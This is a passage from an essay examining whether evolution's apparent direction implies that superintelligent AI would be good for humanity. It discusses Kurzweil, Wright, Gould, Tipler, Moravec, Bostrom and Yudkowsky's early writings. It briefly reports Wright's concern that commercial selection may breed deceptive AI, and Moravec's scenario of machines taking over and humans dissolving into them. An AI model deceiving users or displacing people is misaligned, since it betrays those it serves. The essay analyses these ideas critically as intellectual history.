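Over a century this comes to about 14,800 years of progress, the same order of magnitude as Kurzweil's figure of 20,000. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead, the century brings only about 900 years of progress. There is no agreed unit for progress in general, so it is hard to tell which doubling time is right.

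Kurzweil then connects the trend with religion. He says evolution moves towards greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and observes that believers attribute all of these qualities to God without limit. He states his value premise most boldly when he concludes that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God, albeit never reaching this ideal". But the evidence for progress in these qualities varies greatly. Kurzweil can chart how much computing a dollar buys, back to machines of the 1880s, but he has no such chart for love, and technology has improved just as much for people who use it to do harm as for those who use it to help others.

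Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines so thoroughly that no distinction remains between them. Humanity would then not need a separate superintelligence to be kind to it, because the superintelligent beings would be us. This is an attractive solution to the problem of inclusion, but it leaves out anyone who refuses to merge or cannot afford to, and a merged person might be no kinder to other people than before.

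In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his six epochs and still predicts that AI will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 and that the technological singularity will occur in 2045. He places humanity in the fourth epoch. In the sixth, he expects intelligence to turn ordinary matter into "computronium", which computes as densely as possible. He contrasts the brain, which grew by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, with computing power per dollar, which doubles about every sixteen months. By the time he wrote, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

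Kurzweil's own timeline weakens the case for merging with AI as a way to give it good aims. He expects machines to match people in conversation and exceed the best humans in most fields by 2029, but to connect with the upper layers of our brains only in the 2030s. Powerful AI would therefore be separate from us for some years, and its makers would have to give it good aims in some other way.

Kurzweil thinks a good outcome depends on what people do. He writes that life on Earth will be profoundly better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but that "our very survival is in question" if they fail. The dangers he mentions are engineered pandemics and runaway self-replicating machines. So in 2024 he uses the law of accelerating returns to predict how much power people will have, and relies on careful planning to ensure they survive it.

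### Wright's widening circles of cooperation

Wright explains progress by cooperation. The title of his book *Nonzero* (1999) comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's win is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game both can win or both can lose, as when two people row a leaking boat to shore. Wright (2003), in *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture at Stanford University, used the phrase "nonzero sumness" for what he considered the arc of history. His mechanism has six steps:

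1. Some people could do better together than apart. The Shoshone of the American West usually looked for food as separate families, but when rabbits were plentiful several families hunted together, with a net too large for one family to handle.
2. To gain from this, they must communicate and trust each other not to cheat.
3. New technology makes communication and trust possible over greater distances. Writing keeps a record of debts, and coins let strangers trade.
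4. Groups that take advantage of this grow richer and stronger than their neighbours.
5. The neighbours copy them, join them or lose to them, so larger circles of cooperation spread.
6. Larger and better connected populations invent more, which returns the process to the third step.

Suppose two valleys could each gain 10 a year by exchanging salt for grain, but porters and guards would cost each of them 12, so they don't trade. A new road cuts that cost to 6, and each valley now comes out 4 ahead a year. A third valley that refuses to use the road falls steadily behind, until the others can pay for more soldiers than it can.

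This direction premise is the best explained of the three, because people have reasons to take each step. The steps also require very little goodness. A king who protects foreign merchants only because their taxes pay for his army satisfies every step, and hostility between groups largely drives the fourth and fifth. Wright believes that moral progress tends to follow, since people have less reason to hate those they profit from. Business Insider's *Mankind is facing an apocalyptic moral test, says evolutionary psychologist* summarises his later book, *The Evolution of God*, as describing religion gradually moving towards respect for all people. The mechanism also assumes that each side has something the other wants, which may not be true of humans and a superintelligence.

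Another difficulty arises when the circle of cooperation includes the whole Earth. Wright points to dangers that everyone shares, such as nuclear war, and these do give everyone a reason to cooperate. But groups had reasons to cooperate at the first step too, and many failed to act on them. More successful rivals replaced those groups, but a united planet has no rivals to take over if it cooperates badly or destroys itself.

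Wright is also open to the idea that the process has a purpose. In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) argues that the biologist Richard Dawkins unwittingly helped one argument for purpose while debunking another. Dawkins explained how natural selection, which has no aims, can produce animals that do. Wright suggests that evolution on Earth, which has moved towards ever closer integration, might resemble the growth of an animal, and so might also be the product of some larger process. But embryos grow as they do because they descend from billions of ancestors that grew successfully, and we know of no ancestors of the Earth's biosphere. A purpose of this kind could also easily be cruel, since natural selection gave some wasps the purpose of laying eggs inside living caterpillars.

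### The forecast becomes a condition

In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) applies his view of history to AI, which he considers a threshold in the history of the planet and not only of technology. Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, explains that Wright borrows Teilhard's term "noosphere" for the growth of organisation and thought over three billion years. Wright calls its present stage an unfinished planetary brain whose neurons are human brains. He says he is more conventionally scientific than Teilhard about the forces behind biological evolution. Teilhard gave computers only a supporting role, but Wright expects AIs to make up more and more of the neurons.

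Wright also gives a reason to believe the inheritance premise. In his view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, develop through "a kind of natural selection" that compresses long stretches of human evolution into months of training. He describes a 1986 experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, gave a network of only ninety artificial neurons information about family trees. The information did not include the fact that nieces and nephews differ in sex, but Hinton found from the network's activity that it had learned to separate female relations from male ones. Modern networks likewise learn to represent what words mean without being given the meanings. Wright concludes that the machines have reinvented some features of the human mind.

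The science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy, in Undark's *Book Review*, found it particularly confusing that Wright calls the changes in a network's connections "mutations". His objection is fair, because genetic mutations occur without regard to what an animal needs, whereas the usual training method calculates which way to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. It is the difference between finding the top of a hill by wandering about and by always walking uphill. Both can reach the top, so the comparison with evolution has some merit, but it concerns how abilities arise and not what goals a machine will have.

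Wright worries that selection will favour deceptive machines. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* explains that companies compete for users and so train their AIs to have traits that users like. People often prefer a friend or a lawyer who shades the truth when that is convenient. If Wright is right, AI does continue the evolutionary process, but anyone who defends the inheritance premise in the hope that machines will inherit cooperation has to accept that they might inherit deceit the same way.

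Wright therefore makes the good outcome depend on what people do. He thinks AI makes a global brain more necessary, because he sees no other realistic way to protect human interests, but also more dangerous to build. Some failures would be catastrophic for the planet, and others might be fine for the planet but very bad for human beings. He thinks the future may demand that people become better versions of themselves, and that the consequences may be apocalyptic if they fail. According to Business Insider, he had written before the book that humanity faced "an epic moral test", because it had come close to a global community and might instead dissolve into chaos.

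Wright wants people to pass the test by overcoming tribalism through "cognitive empathy", the understanding of other people's points of view. He recommends meditation, and hopes that AIs will help. Undark's reviewer found it odd to fear AIs and also ask them for guidance, but thought Wright might have a point. The two are not necessarily inconsistent, as doctors often treat the side effects of one drug with another. A bigger problem is that people can understand others without caring about them, as skilled con artists do. Wright also wants people to form a true global community, and Bayesian Investor reports that meditation has made him friendlier to Teilhard's vision of a humanity united by love, which he used to dismiss. Undark's reviewer was not fully satisfied with *The God Test*, Publishers Weekly found it "intriguing but unconvincing", and Bayesian Investor wanted more detail about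 policy.

Treating the good outcome as a condition to be met is more honest than promising it, but it removes most of the reassurance. A student who learns that an exam is extremely important has a reason to study, but no reason to think she will pass. Similarly, three billion years of growing complexity might be evidence that the test was coming, but not evidence of how it will turn out.

### Bacteria, drunkards and the shape of progress

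The direction premise may be easier to believe than it should be, because a real trend can arise without anything driving it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this in *Full House* (1996), published in Britain as *Life's Grandeur*. Life began close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have, which Gould called the left wall. Descendants could hardly become simpler, but they could become more complex, so the range of complexity spread upward.

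His comparison was a drunkard who staggers about beside a wall. Suppose 1,000 drunkards start there. Each is equally likely to step towards the wall or away from it, and stays put if the wall blocks him. After n steps their average distance from the wall is roughly

√(2n/π) steps,

or about 8 for n = 100 and about 80 for n = 10,000. The average keeps rising, and the farthest drunkards get very far indeed. Yet none of them is trying to leave, and the spot beside the wall remains the most crowded.

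According to Gould, bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are, and they had the Earth almost to themselves for more than half of its history. In a passage quoted in prof-pangaea's *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, he asks how progress can be a central thrust of evolution "if complexity's mode", its most common value, "has never changed". The most complex animals, which get most of our attention, are a thin tail at one end of the range.

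Gould used baseball to show how far an extreme can mislead. A batter with an average of 0.400 gets a hit in 40% of his official attempts, and no one in the major leagues had averaged that over a season since 1941. Gould argued that this was because play as a whole had improved, not because batting had got worse, as fans concluded. Ordinary players had come closer to the limits of human ability, so the best no longer stood so far above them. Similarly, a rise in the maximum complexity of life does not show how living things in general are changing.

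This removes the need for a general drive to explain why the upper level rose, but it does not refute Huxley, who said openly that he was measuring that level. Gould had not always been so sceptical. Dresow (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s*, writes that Gould first had to give up the idea that most animal groups had become more mechanically efficient over their history.

*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical account, takes Gould to mean that organisms wander into complexity without natural selection producing it. That would be absurd for an eye, which needs many parts that work together, but Gould's argument doesn't require it. Selection can build eyes in one line and remove them in another, as it has in many cave fish, and the average complexity across all lines may still follow a drunkard's walk. In *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky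 accuses Gould of deliberately pretending that other biologists believed in a drive towards progress. If the accusation is fair, it damages Gould's reputation but strengthens his conclusion, because his supposed opponents already agreed with him.

In 1994 Daniel McShea gave biologists a way to distinguish passive trends, in which lineages spread away from a boundary, from driven trends, in which change in one direction is more likely throughout the range. If random walkers start at a wall and each step has a 60% chance of being away from it, their average distance after 10,000 steps is about 2,000 steps, and hardly any remain beside the wall. One test for a driven trend is therefore whether minimum complexity rises along with the maximum. Another is whether descendants are more often more complex than their ancestors than simpler. The third is whether a group that started far from the boundary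 has a lopsided spread, which the boundary could not have produced.

The results depend on what biologists measure. The survival of bacteria counts strongly against a drive that affects all of life. McShea compared the backbones of fossil mammals with those of their descendants and found no bias towards greater complexity. But in 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and two colleagues found that crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs in many separate lines, which looks driven. In 2015 Noel Heim and colleagues found that the average body volume of marine animals had grown about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, more than random drift could explain. Much of that growth came from the success of groups that were already large. Size is also a poor guide to intelligence, since crows are much smaller than cows but more intelligent.

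Even a passive trend is enough to predict that something more complex will probably appear eventually. But if a disaster killed the most complex forms, a passive trend would give no reason to expect recovery, beyond the chance that life would slowly spread into complex forms again. The bacteria hardly matter for AI, though, because companies deliberately make their systems more capable. That trend is clearly driven, but by engineers, investors and customers.

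### Major transitions and repeated inventions

Gould's argument is weaker against the series of major transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995. In these transitions, things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into the complex cells of animals and plants, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted human language, which allowed a new way of passing on information.

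These transitions are the best biological support for Wright. They involve cooperation on ever larger scales, and the same sort of change occurred more than once. Biologists also understand fairly well what makes it possible. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, both in numbers of offspring, and r measures how closely they are related. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so an animal that gives up one offspring of its own must allow a sibling to raise more than two extra. The cells of a body descend from a single egg and are almost identical genetically, so r is close to 1 and they will do nearly anything for each other.

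An experiment suggests that the transition to multicellular life can start surprisingly easily. William Ratcliff and colleagues grew single-celled yeast and kept only the cells that sank fastest. Within about two months, they had clusters that reproduced as clusters. In 2023 the group reported that some lines had formed clusters visible to the naked eye, around 20,000 times their original size, after about 3,000 generations. But the researchers had chosen conditions that favored larger clusters. Single-celled organisms are still abundant because most live where being single-celled works very well.

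Closer cooperation within a group can also accompany fierce conflict with outsiders. Argentine ants in California cooperate within their colonies but fight neighbouring colonies to the death along their borders. A superintelligence that treated outsiders this way would not be benevolent, even if it cooperated closely with its own group.

Another argument for direction is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that work like cameras, although their common ancestor had no such eyes. Crows and apes both make tools. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris concluded in 2003 that something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable once life had begun. Gould, by contrast, thought that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, nothing like us would appear.

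Convergent evolution supports a middle position. Fairly clever animals have evolved several times, so they are probably not a fluke. Language and advanced technology have appeared only once on Earth, and we can't infer from one case how likely they were. In 2025 Daniel Mills and three colleagues challenged the view that our evolution needed several extremely improbable steps. They argued that some of those steps may have been likely once conditions such as oxygen supply allowed them. This is a serious possibility, but they did not claim to have proved it.

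Rare evolutionary outcomes also occur in laboratories. Richard Lenski's group has been evolving twelve populations of bacteria under the same conditions since 1988. Citrate was always present in their flasks, but only one population evolved the ability to feed on it when oxygen was available, and this took more than 30,000 generations. Other changes were often much more similar across populations. Evolution can be fairly predictable in most respects while an important change still depends on luck.

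More recent work tries to state a general law. The astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that functional information increases whenever many arrangements of a system form and are subject to selection for some function. They use the definition

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform the function at least as well as the one in question. If one random molecule in 1,024 sticks to a certain virus with a given strength, achieving that strength takes 10 bits. If only one in about a million sticks more firmly, the greater strength takes 20 bits.

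Functional information is close to Kurzweil's idea of order as information that fits a purpose, but more precise. It is meant to cover minerals and stars as well as living things. It is still a proposal, partly because F is known only for simple systems and someone has to choose the function before calculating F. More importantly here, the formula treats all functions alike, so a snake's venom gains functional information as it gets better at stopping a mouse's heart.

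### The evidence for a trend towards kindness

There is good evidence that the greatest complexity found on Earth has increased, that cooperative groups and fairly intelligent animals have evolved repeatedly, and that technology and human societies have grown enormously. None of these is a trend towards kindness. There is only weak evidence that all living things are driven towards complexity, and whether human-level intelligence was inevitable remains an open question.

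Kindness and exploitation have both evolved many times. Mammals, birds, some frogs and burying beetles look after their young, but exploitation is at least as good an example of convergence. In 2016 Sara Weinstein and Armand Kuris counted 223 separate origins of parasitism among animals. Natural selection favours either care or parasitism where it leads to more descendants.

If there is a trend toward kindness anywhere, it is in human history, where Huxley thought ethical values first became part of evolution. Wright can point out that most people now have far more to do with foreigners than their ancestors did, and that every country has abolished legal slavery. But the Atlantic slave trade also depended on widening circles of cooperation. Shipowners, bankers, insurers and kings on three continents worked together profitably for centuries to ship enslaved people as cargo. The trade ended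 after enslaved people rebelled and their allies campaigned against it for decades.

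## What the first singularitarians took from these ideas

Between about 1988 and 2001, a small circle of roboticists, programmers and science fiction writers turned the prospect of superintelligent machines into a cause. Some of their writing closely resembles that of Teilhard, Tipler or Huxley, but the resemblance doesn't show that they had read them. A shared belief that intelligence has grown over time is weak evidence of influence, since anyone could pick it up from a biology textbook. A citation, a recollection of reading a particular book, or an unusual idea in common is much better evidence.

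The singularitarians might have taken four beliefs from the cosmic thinkers: that superintelligence is inevitable, that history has a single destination, that this destination is good, and that people have a duty to hasten it. Someone can hold any of these without the others. A doctor, for example, can believe that death is inevitable without believing that it is good or that anyone should hasten it.

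### Who had read whom

The best-documented link is between Tipler and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) cites both of Tipler's books and describes their cosmology as consistent with Moravec's own. He retells the collapse of the universe in detail, including the event horizons that life must avoid, and reports the suggestion that the final mind in effect makes our universe real by interpreting everything that ever happened. He mentions Teilhard only in a parenthesis, misspelling his name, as the Jesuit from whom Tipler borrowed a term.

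Moravec's earlier work only resembles these ideas. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), describes evolution as "blind chance that nevertheless makes progress". Genes gave rise to nervous systems that learn, then to culture and then to machines, and each stage works faster than the one before, much as in Huxley's three sectors. The article ends with a civilisation that spreads outward from the Sun and might merge with others to turn the whole universe into one thinking entity.

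Moravec's union resembles Teilhard's but is almost its opposite. Teilhard thought that people would become more distinct as they came together in love, whereas Moravec expects them to swap and shuffle pieces of their memories until "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning". His civilisations merge by negotiation and need only a way to translate each other's memories.

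The philosopher Eric Steinhart believes that Teilhard's influence went much further. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, Steinhart (2008) claims that Moravec and Kurzweil took up Teilhard's work, and describes how it could have reached them. Barrow and Tipler developed their own version of the Omega Point, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human abilities, took ideas from them. Moravec did take ideas from them, but Tipler had replaced Teilhard's theory with a different one and kept the name, so very little of Teilhard's thought reached Moravec this way.

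In Kurzweil's case, Steinhart relies on parallels with Teilhard. He openly divides Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs, although his own summary of what Teilhard observed has four stages: stars, planets, life and intelligence. He also replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" because he considers panpsychism obsolete. Much of the resemblance between the two men therefore comes from Steinhart's changes. These changes suit his aim of making Teilhard useful to transhumanists, but the resemblance is weak evidence about what Kurzweil had read.

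Steinhart adds that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. This is possible, because people often adopt ideas without knowing who originated them, and some people in these circles certainly knew Teilhard's work. The novelist David Brin mentioned Teilhard's "big fans" in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of short responses to Vinge. But transhumanists who had reached similar ideas independently, from biology and computing, would also know nothing of Teilhard. Steinhart's claim is therefore plausible for the general culture but unproven for Kurzweil.

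Other scholars have argued about the resemblance, though their comparisons don't settle who learned what from whom. Ilia Delio, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, denies that Teilhard wanted to overcome biological limits through technology. Steinhart cites good passages against her, including one in which Teilhard hopes that thought might "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". The theologian Michael DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, groups Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler together because all three give technology ultimate significance.

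Vinge's 1993 essay cites Barrow and Tipler only in passing, in a remark that a lifetime might last as long as people can make the universe survive. Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He immediately thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." An early guide for newcomers, the *Singularitarian FAQ*, calls the singularity "a turning point in the history of the universe", but its recommended reading is Vinge, an introduction by Dani Eder, Yudkowsky's website and a critical discussion of Vinge's idea, with nothing by Teilhard or Tipler.

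### Inevitability

The extropians, a transhumanist movement of the 1990s with its own magazine and a busy mailing list, argued about Tipler for years. Their name came from "extropy", a word for growing order and intelligence. Max More, the philosopher who helped found the movement, described extropy as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish, and denied that it was a real force. Steinhart, however, uses the word for a cosmic force like Teilhard's radial energy when he explains Teilhard.

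Anders Sandberg, a young Swedish scientist, explained Tipler's ideas to others on the list. In April 1997 he distinguished Tipler's scenario, in which life could continue forever in a collapsing universe, from Tipler's theory that it must. He liked the scenario but thought the theory was flawed. The following year, a member called Hara Ra asked for a summary of *The Physics of Immortality*. Sandberg (1998), in *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, replied that the possibility was "fairly accepted" and that the disagreements over it were mainly technical. Physicists were harsher, but even Tipler's admirers on the list could accept that the scenario was possible without accepting that it was certain.

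Sandberg warned on his web pages about Tipler's Omega Point that evolution would not necessarily produce a form of life that lasts for ever. One might expect it to, since living things tend to get better at surviving in a given environment, but evolution is blind and many groups have ended up in dead ends. Like Huxley, he gave insects as an example. He thought intelligent life might trap itself in a similar way.

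He also found a practical difficulty with steering the collapse. Distant parts of the universe would have to cooperate, but they could not communicate until the steering had worked. He complained that whenever such a threat to life came up, Tipler dismissed it because it would contradict his theory.

Moravec's confidence came from the price of computers. He estimated that the human retina sends a million results to the brain ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each one:

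1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

He estimated that the whole brain computes as much as 10,000 retinas, or 10 trillion instructions per second, about a million times the power of a desktop computer in 1989. Computing had become 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected personal computers to make up the millionfold difference and match the brain in forty years. The forecast is easy to check. It relies on engineers continuing to improve their machines and does not depend on the universe having a direction.

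Other forecasts had less support. Brin wrote that he believed in a high likelihood of a singularity because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed to grow wiser fast to survive. Teilhard had reasoned similarly when he said that the universe would make no sense if thought failed. But needing an outcome doesn't make it likely. Brin also thought people in Western countries had never been better educated or wiser, which is some evidence for his forecast, but it supports hope more than certainty.

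Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* doubted that any runaway process would stay runaway, arguing that real systems have friction and that most of humanity would not take part. Yudkowsky later objected to treating a steep curve as a reliable prediction. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a message from July 2001, he pointed out that world population growth fits a curve that reaches infinity in 2029. People had confused that infinity with Vinge's singularity, though the curve has nothing to do with smarter minds. The population will not become infinite, so a curve that fits the past well can still give an absurd prediction.

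### One destination or several

Tipler expected life to end as a single godlike being. In *The Tiplerian Scenario*, Sandberg reports this as Tipler's opinion without endorsing it. On his critical page, Sandberg imagined several other endings. A benevolent being might bring everyone back to life in paradise, a complex program might exist only to survive, or rival beings might compete for ever without reaching a final state. All of these could have unlimited computing power, so Tipler's physics doesn't favour the benevolent ending.

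Cosma Shalizi, a critic of Tipler, remarked that a universe that goes on forever has infinite time for "error, coincidence and malice". Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, answered that it also has infinite time for forethought and avoiding errors. Sandberg found Porter's answer interesting but unconvincing, because several superhuman beings might use all that forethought and still never merge. He seems right, since two rival companies can each plan brilliantly for a century without merging.

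Bostrom, then a young philosopher, made the most useful contribution on this point with what he called the track hypothesis, in his part of *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. A superintelligence would have the technology to arrange the world as it liked, so its creator's values would largely determine the future. Each plausible set of values defines a final state that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour. The future is therefore like a railway junction. A train will follow whichever line it takes to the end, but nothing about the junction determines which line that is.

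This keeps the idea that history could settle into a lasting final state, so it looks a little like an Omega Point theory, but it leaves the choice of that state to people or to accident. Kurzweil similarly left the end of the universe open. In a 1999 passage that Steinhart quotes, he calls the fate of the universe "a decision yet to be made".

Brin disliked the idea of a single destination, even if it could be reached. Thinking of Teilhard's union and the similar end in Tipler's book, he objected to a giant mind that absorbs everyone and "proceeds to think just one thought at a time". He preferred that people stay individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. Teilhard said he wanted this too, so Brin was rejecting the popular version of Teilhard more than the original.

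### Whether the destination would be good

Tipler's case for kindness at the end of time convinced few of the people whose arguments about it survive in these sources. Sandberg accepted that cooperative strategies can beat selfish ones, but noted that some simulations produce cycles. In a trading game like the one described earlier, traders who punish cheats do well and gradually drive them out. Once the cheats are gone, traders who trust everybody do just as well as those who punish, so their numbers can grow. A new cheat can then earn 5 in every round instead of 3, because hardly anyone retaliates, and cheating spreads again. Sandberg suggested that, given infinite time, the last minds might fight an infinite number of "wars in Heaven".

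Having enough computing power to resurrect the dead would not ensure that a superintelligence did so, or did so kindly. In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg joked that the program for resurrecting everybody could run as a screensaver on Omega's desktop. But on his web pages he warned that selfish or sadistic beings could just as easily resurrect people into an eternal hell. The extropians were still discussing Tipler in May 2001, when Sandberg, in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, quoted a member who suspected that, if progress has no upper limit, information from remote sources might not interest advanced minds, except perhaps as antiquarians. If this is right, Tipler cannot assume that such minds would resurrect the dead out of curiosity.

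Moravec described resurrection before Tipler's 1994 book appeared. According to Ed Regis, a journalist quoted in The New Atlantis, Moravec had worked out in *Mind Children* how a powerful enough computer might restore long-dead minds, perhaps including Isaac Newton's, from the information that survives. In the same book, Moravec predicts that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He calls this a "genetic takeover". It is a version of the inheritance premise, with culture in place of genes. In a line that Rasmus reproduces from the book, Moravec promises a future that is "postbiological or even supernatural" rather than oblivion.

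Moravec did not promise that humanity's heirs would be kind. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a universe converted into computers, where programs trade in memory and processing time. Programs that cannot pay to keep running shrink and disappear. A human mind would be as clumsy there as someone in a diving suit among dolphins. To keep up, it would replace its parts one by one with better ones bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left. The surviving minds would care about our concerns roughly as much as we care about those of bacteria.

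Future minds might still simulate our past occasionally. Moravec calculated that a single solar system, using 100 atoms to store each bit, could hold 10³⁰ simulated cities of a million people each. With so much room, minds that spent only a tiny fraction of their effort on the past would replay human history many times. If they replayed it 99 times, and the people inside could not tell a replay from the original, someone living through it should put the chance of being in the original at 1 in 100. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded by Elon University, Moravec concluded that we almost certainly live in a simulation. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that future minds will choose to simulate us and that simulated people are conscious.

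*Pigs in Cyberspace* mentions neither Teilhard nor Tipler, and its replays of the past are nothing like Tipler's paradise, since some would be accurate and others artistically altered, depending on what the remembering mind wanted. Moravec published the essay in *Extropy*, the extropians' magazine, in March 1993, so its readers read about a version of the resurrection without a loving God the year before Tipler's book came out.

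His later essay is bleaker still, even though it adopts Tipler's idea of a final mind. Moravec argues that every possible world exists in the way that numbers do, whether or not anyone simulates it. The suffering in a simulation would exist even if nobody ran it, so a person who ran one full of pain would not necessarily be more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. If he is right, simulating a paradise adds no happiness to reality either, and Tipler's last minds would have no reason to resurrect people for their own sake.

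Vinge was careful not to promise a good outcome. In the abstract of his essay, he asked whether the coming change could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He compared the change with the evolution of humans, but only to explain its speed. Animals have to wait for natural selection to test a solution in the real world, whereas people can test one in their heads, thousands of times faster. Near the end he did express a view close to Wright's, that the new era fits a tradition of change and cooperation that might be older than life. But he also wrote that the era might be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil.

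Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", offered a different reason for hope. He suggested that nobody would need to steal if a machine could make whatever they wanted. Such abundance would probably reduce some kinds of crime, but it would do less to stop people who want power over others. A superintelligence with very large plans might also still run short of matter and energy.

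Bostrom disagreed with people who expected intelligence itself to produce goodness. He thought it a mistake to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt against its goals and choose a "worthy" one. People might do that, but a superintelligence need not have human psychology, and it could want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought that only a serious mistake would give a superintelligence values its makers had not intended, and he could hardly imagine why anyone would choose to build one that wanted park benches. That now looks too optimistic about engineering, but his point about intelligence and goals still holds, and he made it fourteen years before he published the orthogonality thesis under that name.

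Yudkowsky was among those who expected intelligence to produce goodness. He comes closest to cosmic purpose in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), where he writes, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He gives every other technological species the same role, though nobody has observed one. He supports this only with a technological argument, a version of Good's intelligence explosion. He expects this to happen "unless we blow ourselves to dust first", so he doesn't think the universe guarantees it.

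In Yudkowsky's argument, the outcome is good because a superintelligence would discover an objective morality. He reasons roughly that if nothing truly matters, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do. If something does matter, a superintelligence will be better than humans at finding out what it is and bringing it about. He concludes that people should create one, even if they have no idea what the meaning of life is.

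Let p be the probability that something truly matters, and v the amount by which a superintelligence would then improve the world. The expected gain from creating one is

p × v + (1 − p) × 0 = pv.

If v is positive, the gain is positive however small p is. The argument is clever because it seems to derive a goal from almost complete ignorance. But v is positive only if the superintelligence would act on the truth it found, and it could know that truth without being moved by it, just as a historian can learn the rules of a medieval monastery without wanting to follow them. Yudkowsky could reply that real moral truths, unlike monastic rules, move anyone who understands them, but that is the Kantian hope again, and the argument assumes it.

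The argument therefore relies on moral reasoning, not cosmic purpose. It also doesn't guarantee that humans survive. In his remarks about a "Shiva-Singularity", Yudkowsky accepted that the objectively right outcome might not include them.

### The duty to hasten it

Yudkowsky (1996) announced his best-known early essay to the extropians at seventeen, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The announcement gives the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" This meaning was "interim" because superintelligences were to find the real one.

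He probably didn't get this urgency from Tipler. If life is bound to reach Tipler's Omega Point and everyone will wake up there, it makes little difference whether superintelligence arrives in 2020 or 2200. Sandberg complained that Tipler's promise didn't encourage people to seek immortality for themselves, since the Omega Point would supply it later. In a passage Broderick quotes, Sandberg also warned that treating the singularity as "Destiny" makes many people feel helpless. Belief in inevitability can make people passive, though it made many Marxists work harder.

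*Staring into the Singularity* gives a much more ordinary reason to hurry. Yudkowsky wrote that he had had enough of dictatorships, disease and hunger, and of a world in which 150,000 people die every day. If a singularity would end those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 55 million more. This is a powerful argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the universe.

The same arithmetic can favour delay. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and the 55 million deaths in a year amount to roughly 0.9% of them. Counting only those people, spending a year making the singularity safer would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.9 percentage points. In his early writing, Yudkowsky left out this argument for delay because he expected a superintelligence to do what was right.

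His essay's call to hurry was also hard to reconcile with its claim that the future is unknowable. According to the announcement, the essay explained that discussing life after the singularity was futile because nobody can comprehend minds smarter than human. Bostrom, discussing Vinge's idea rather than Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know which actions today would make it better, and there is no reason to try. The same ignorance undermines the duty to hurry, because people have no reason to rush toward an outcome they know nothing about.

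Yudkowsky soon became less strict about this. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) offered "educated guesses" about life after the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) treated the future as something people have to navigate, listed the technologies and resources they would need, and proposed an institution to do the work. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which opened in July 2000, and much of the plan was out of date almost at once. He later changed his mind about far more than the plan, and on his website he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

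## Whether evolution's direction would make its outcome good, and for whom

Even if evolution does tend towards greater mind, and superintelligent machines would continue that trend, the argument would still need the value premise (that what evolution tends towards is good) and the inclusion premise (that it is good for people who are already alive). Victorian thinkers were already arguing about the value premise, because many of Darwin's readers assumed that whatever evolution favours must be an improvement.

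### From "more evolved" to "better"

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, attacked this assumption in an 1893 Oxford lecture called "Evolution and Ethics". He blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". Fitness depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere froze again, the fittest organisms might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Evolution may explain why people have both kind and cruel impulses, but since both are inherited, their ancestry gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

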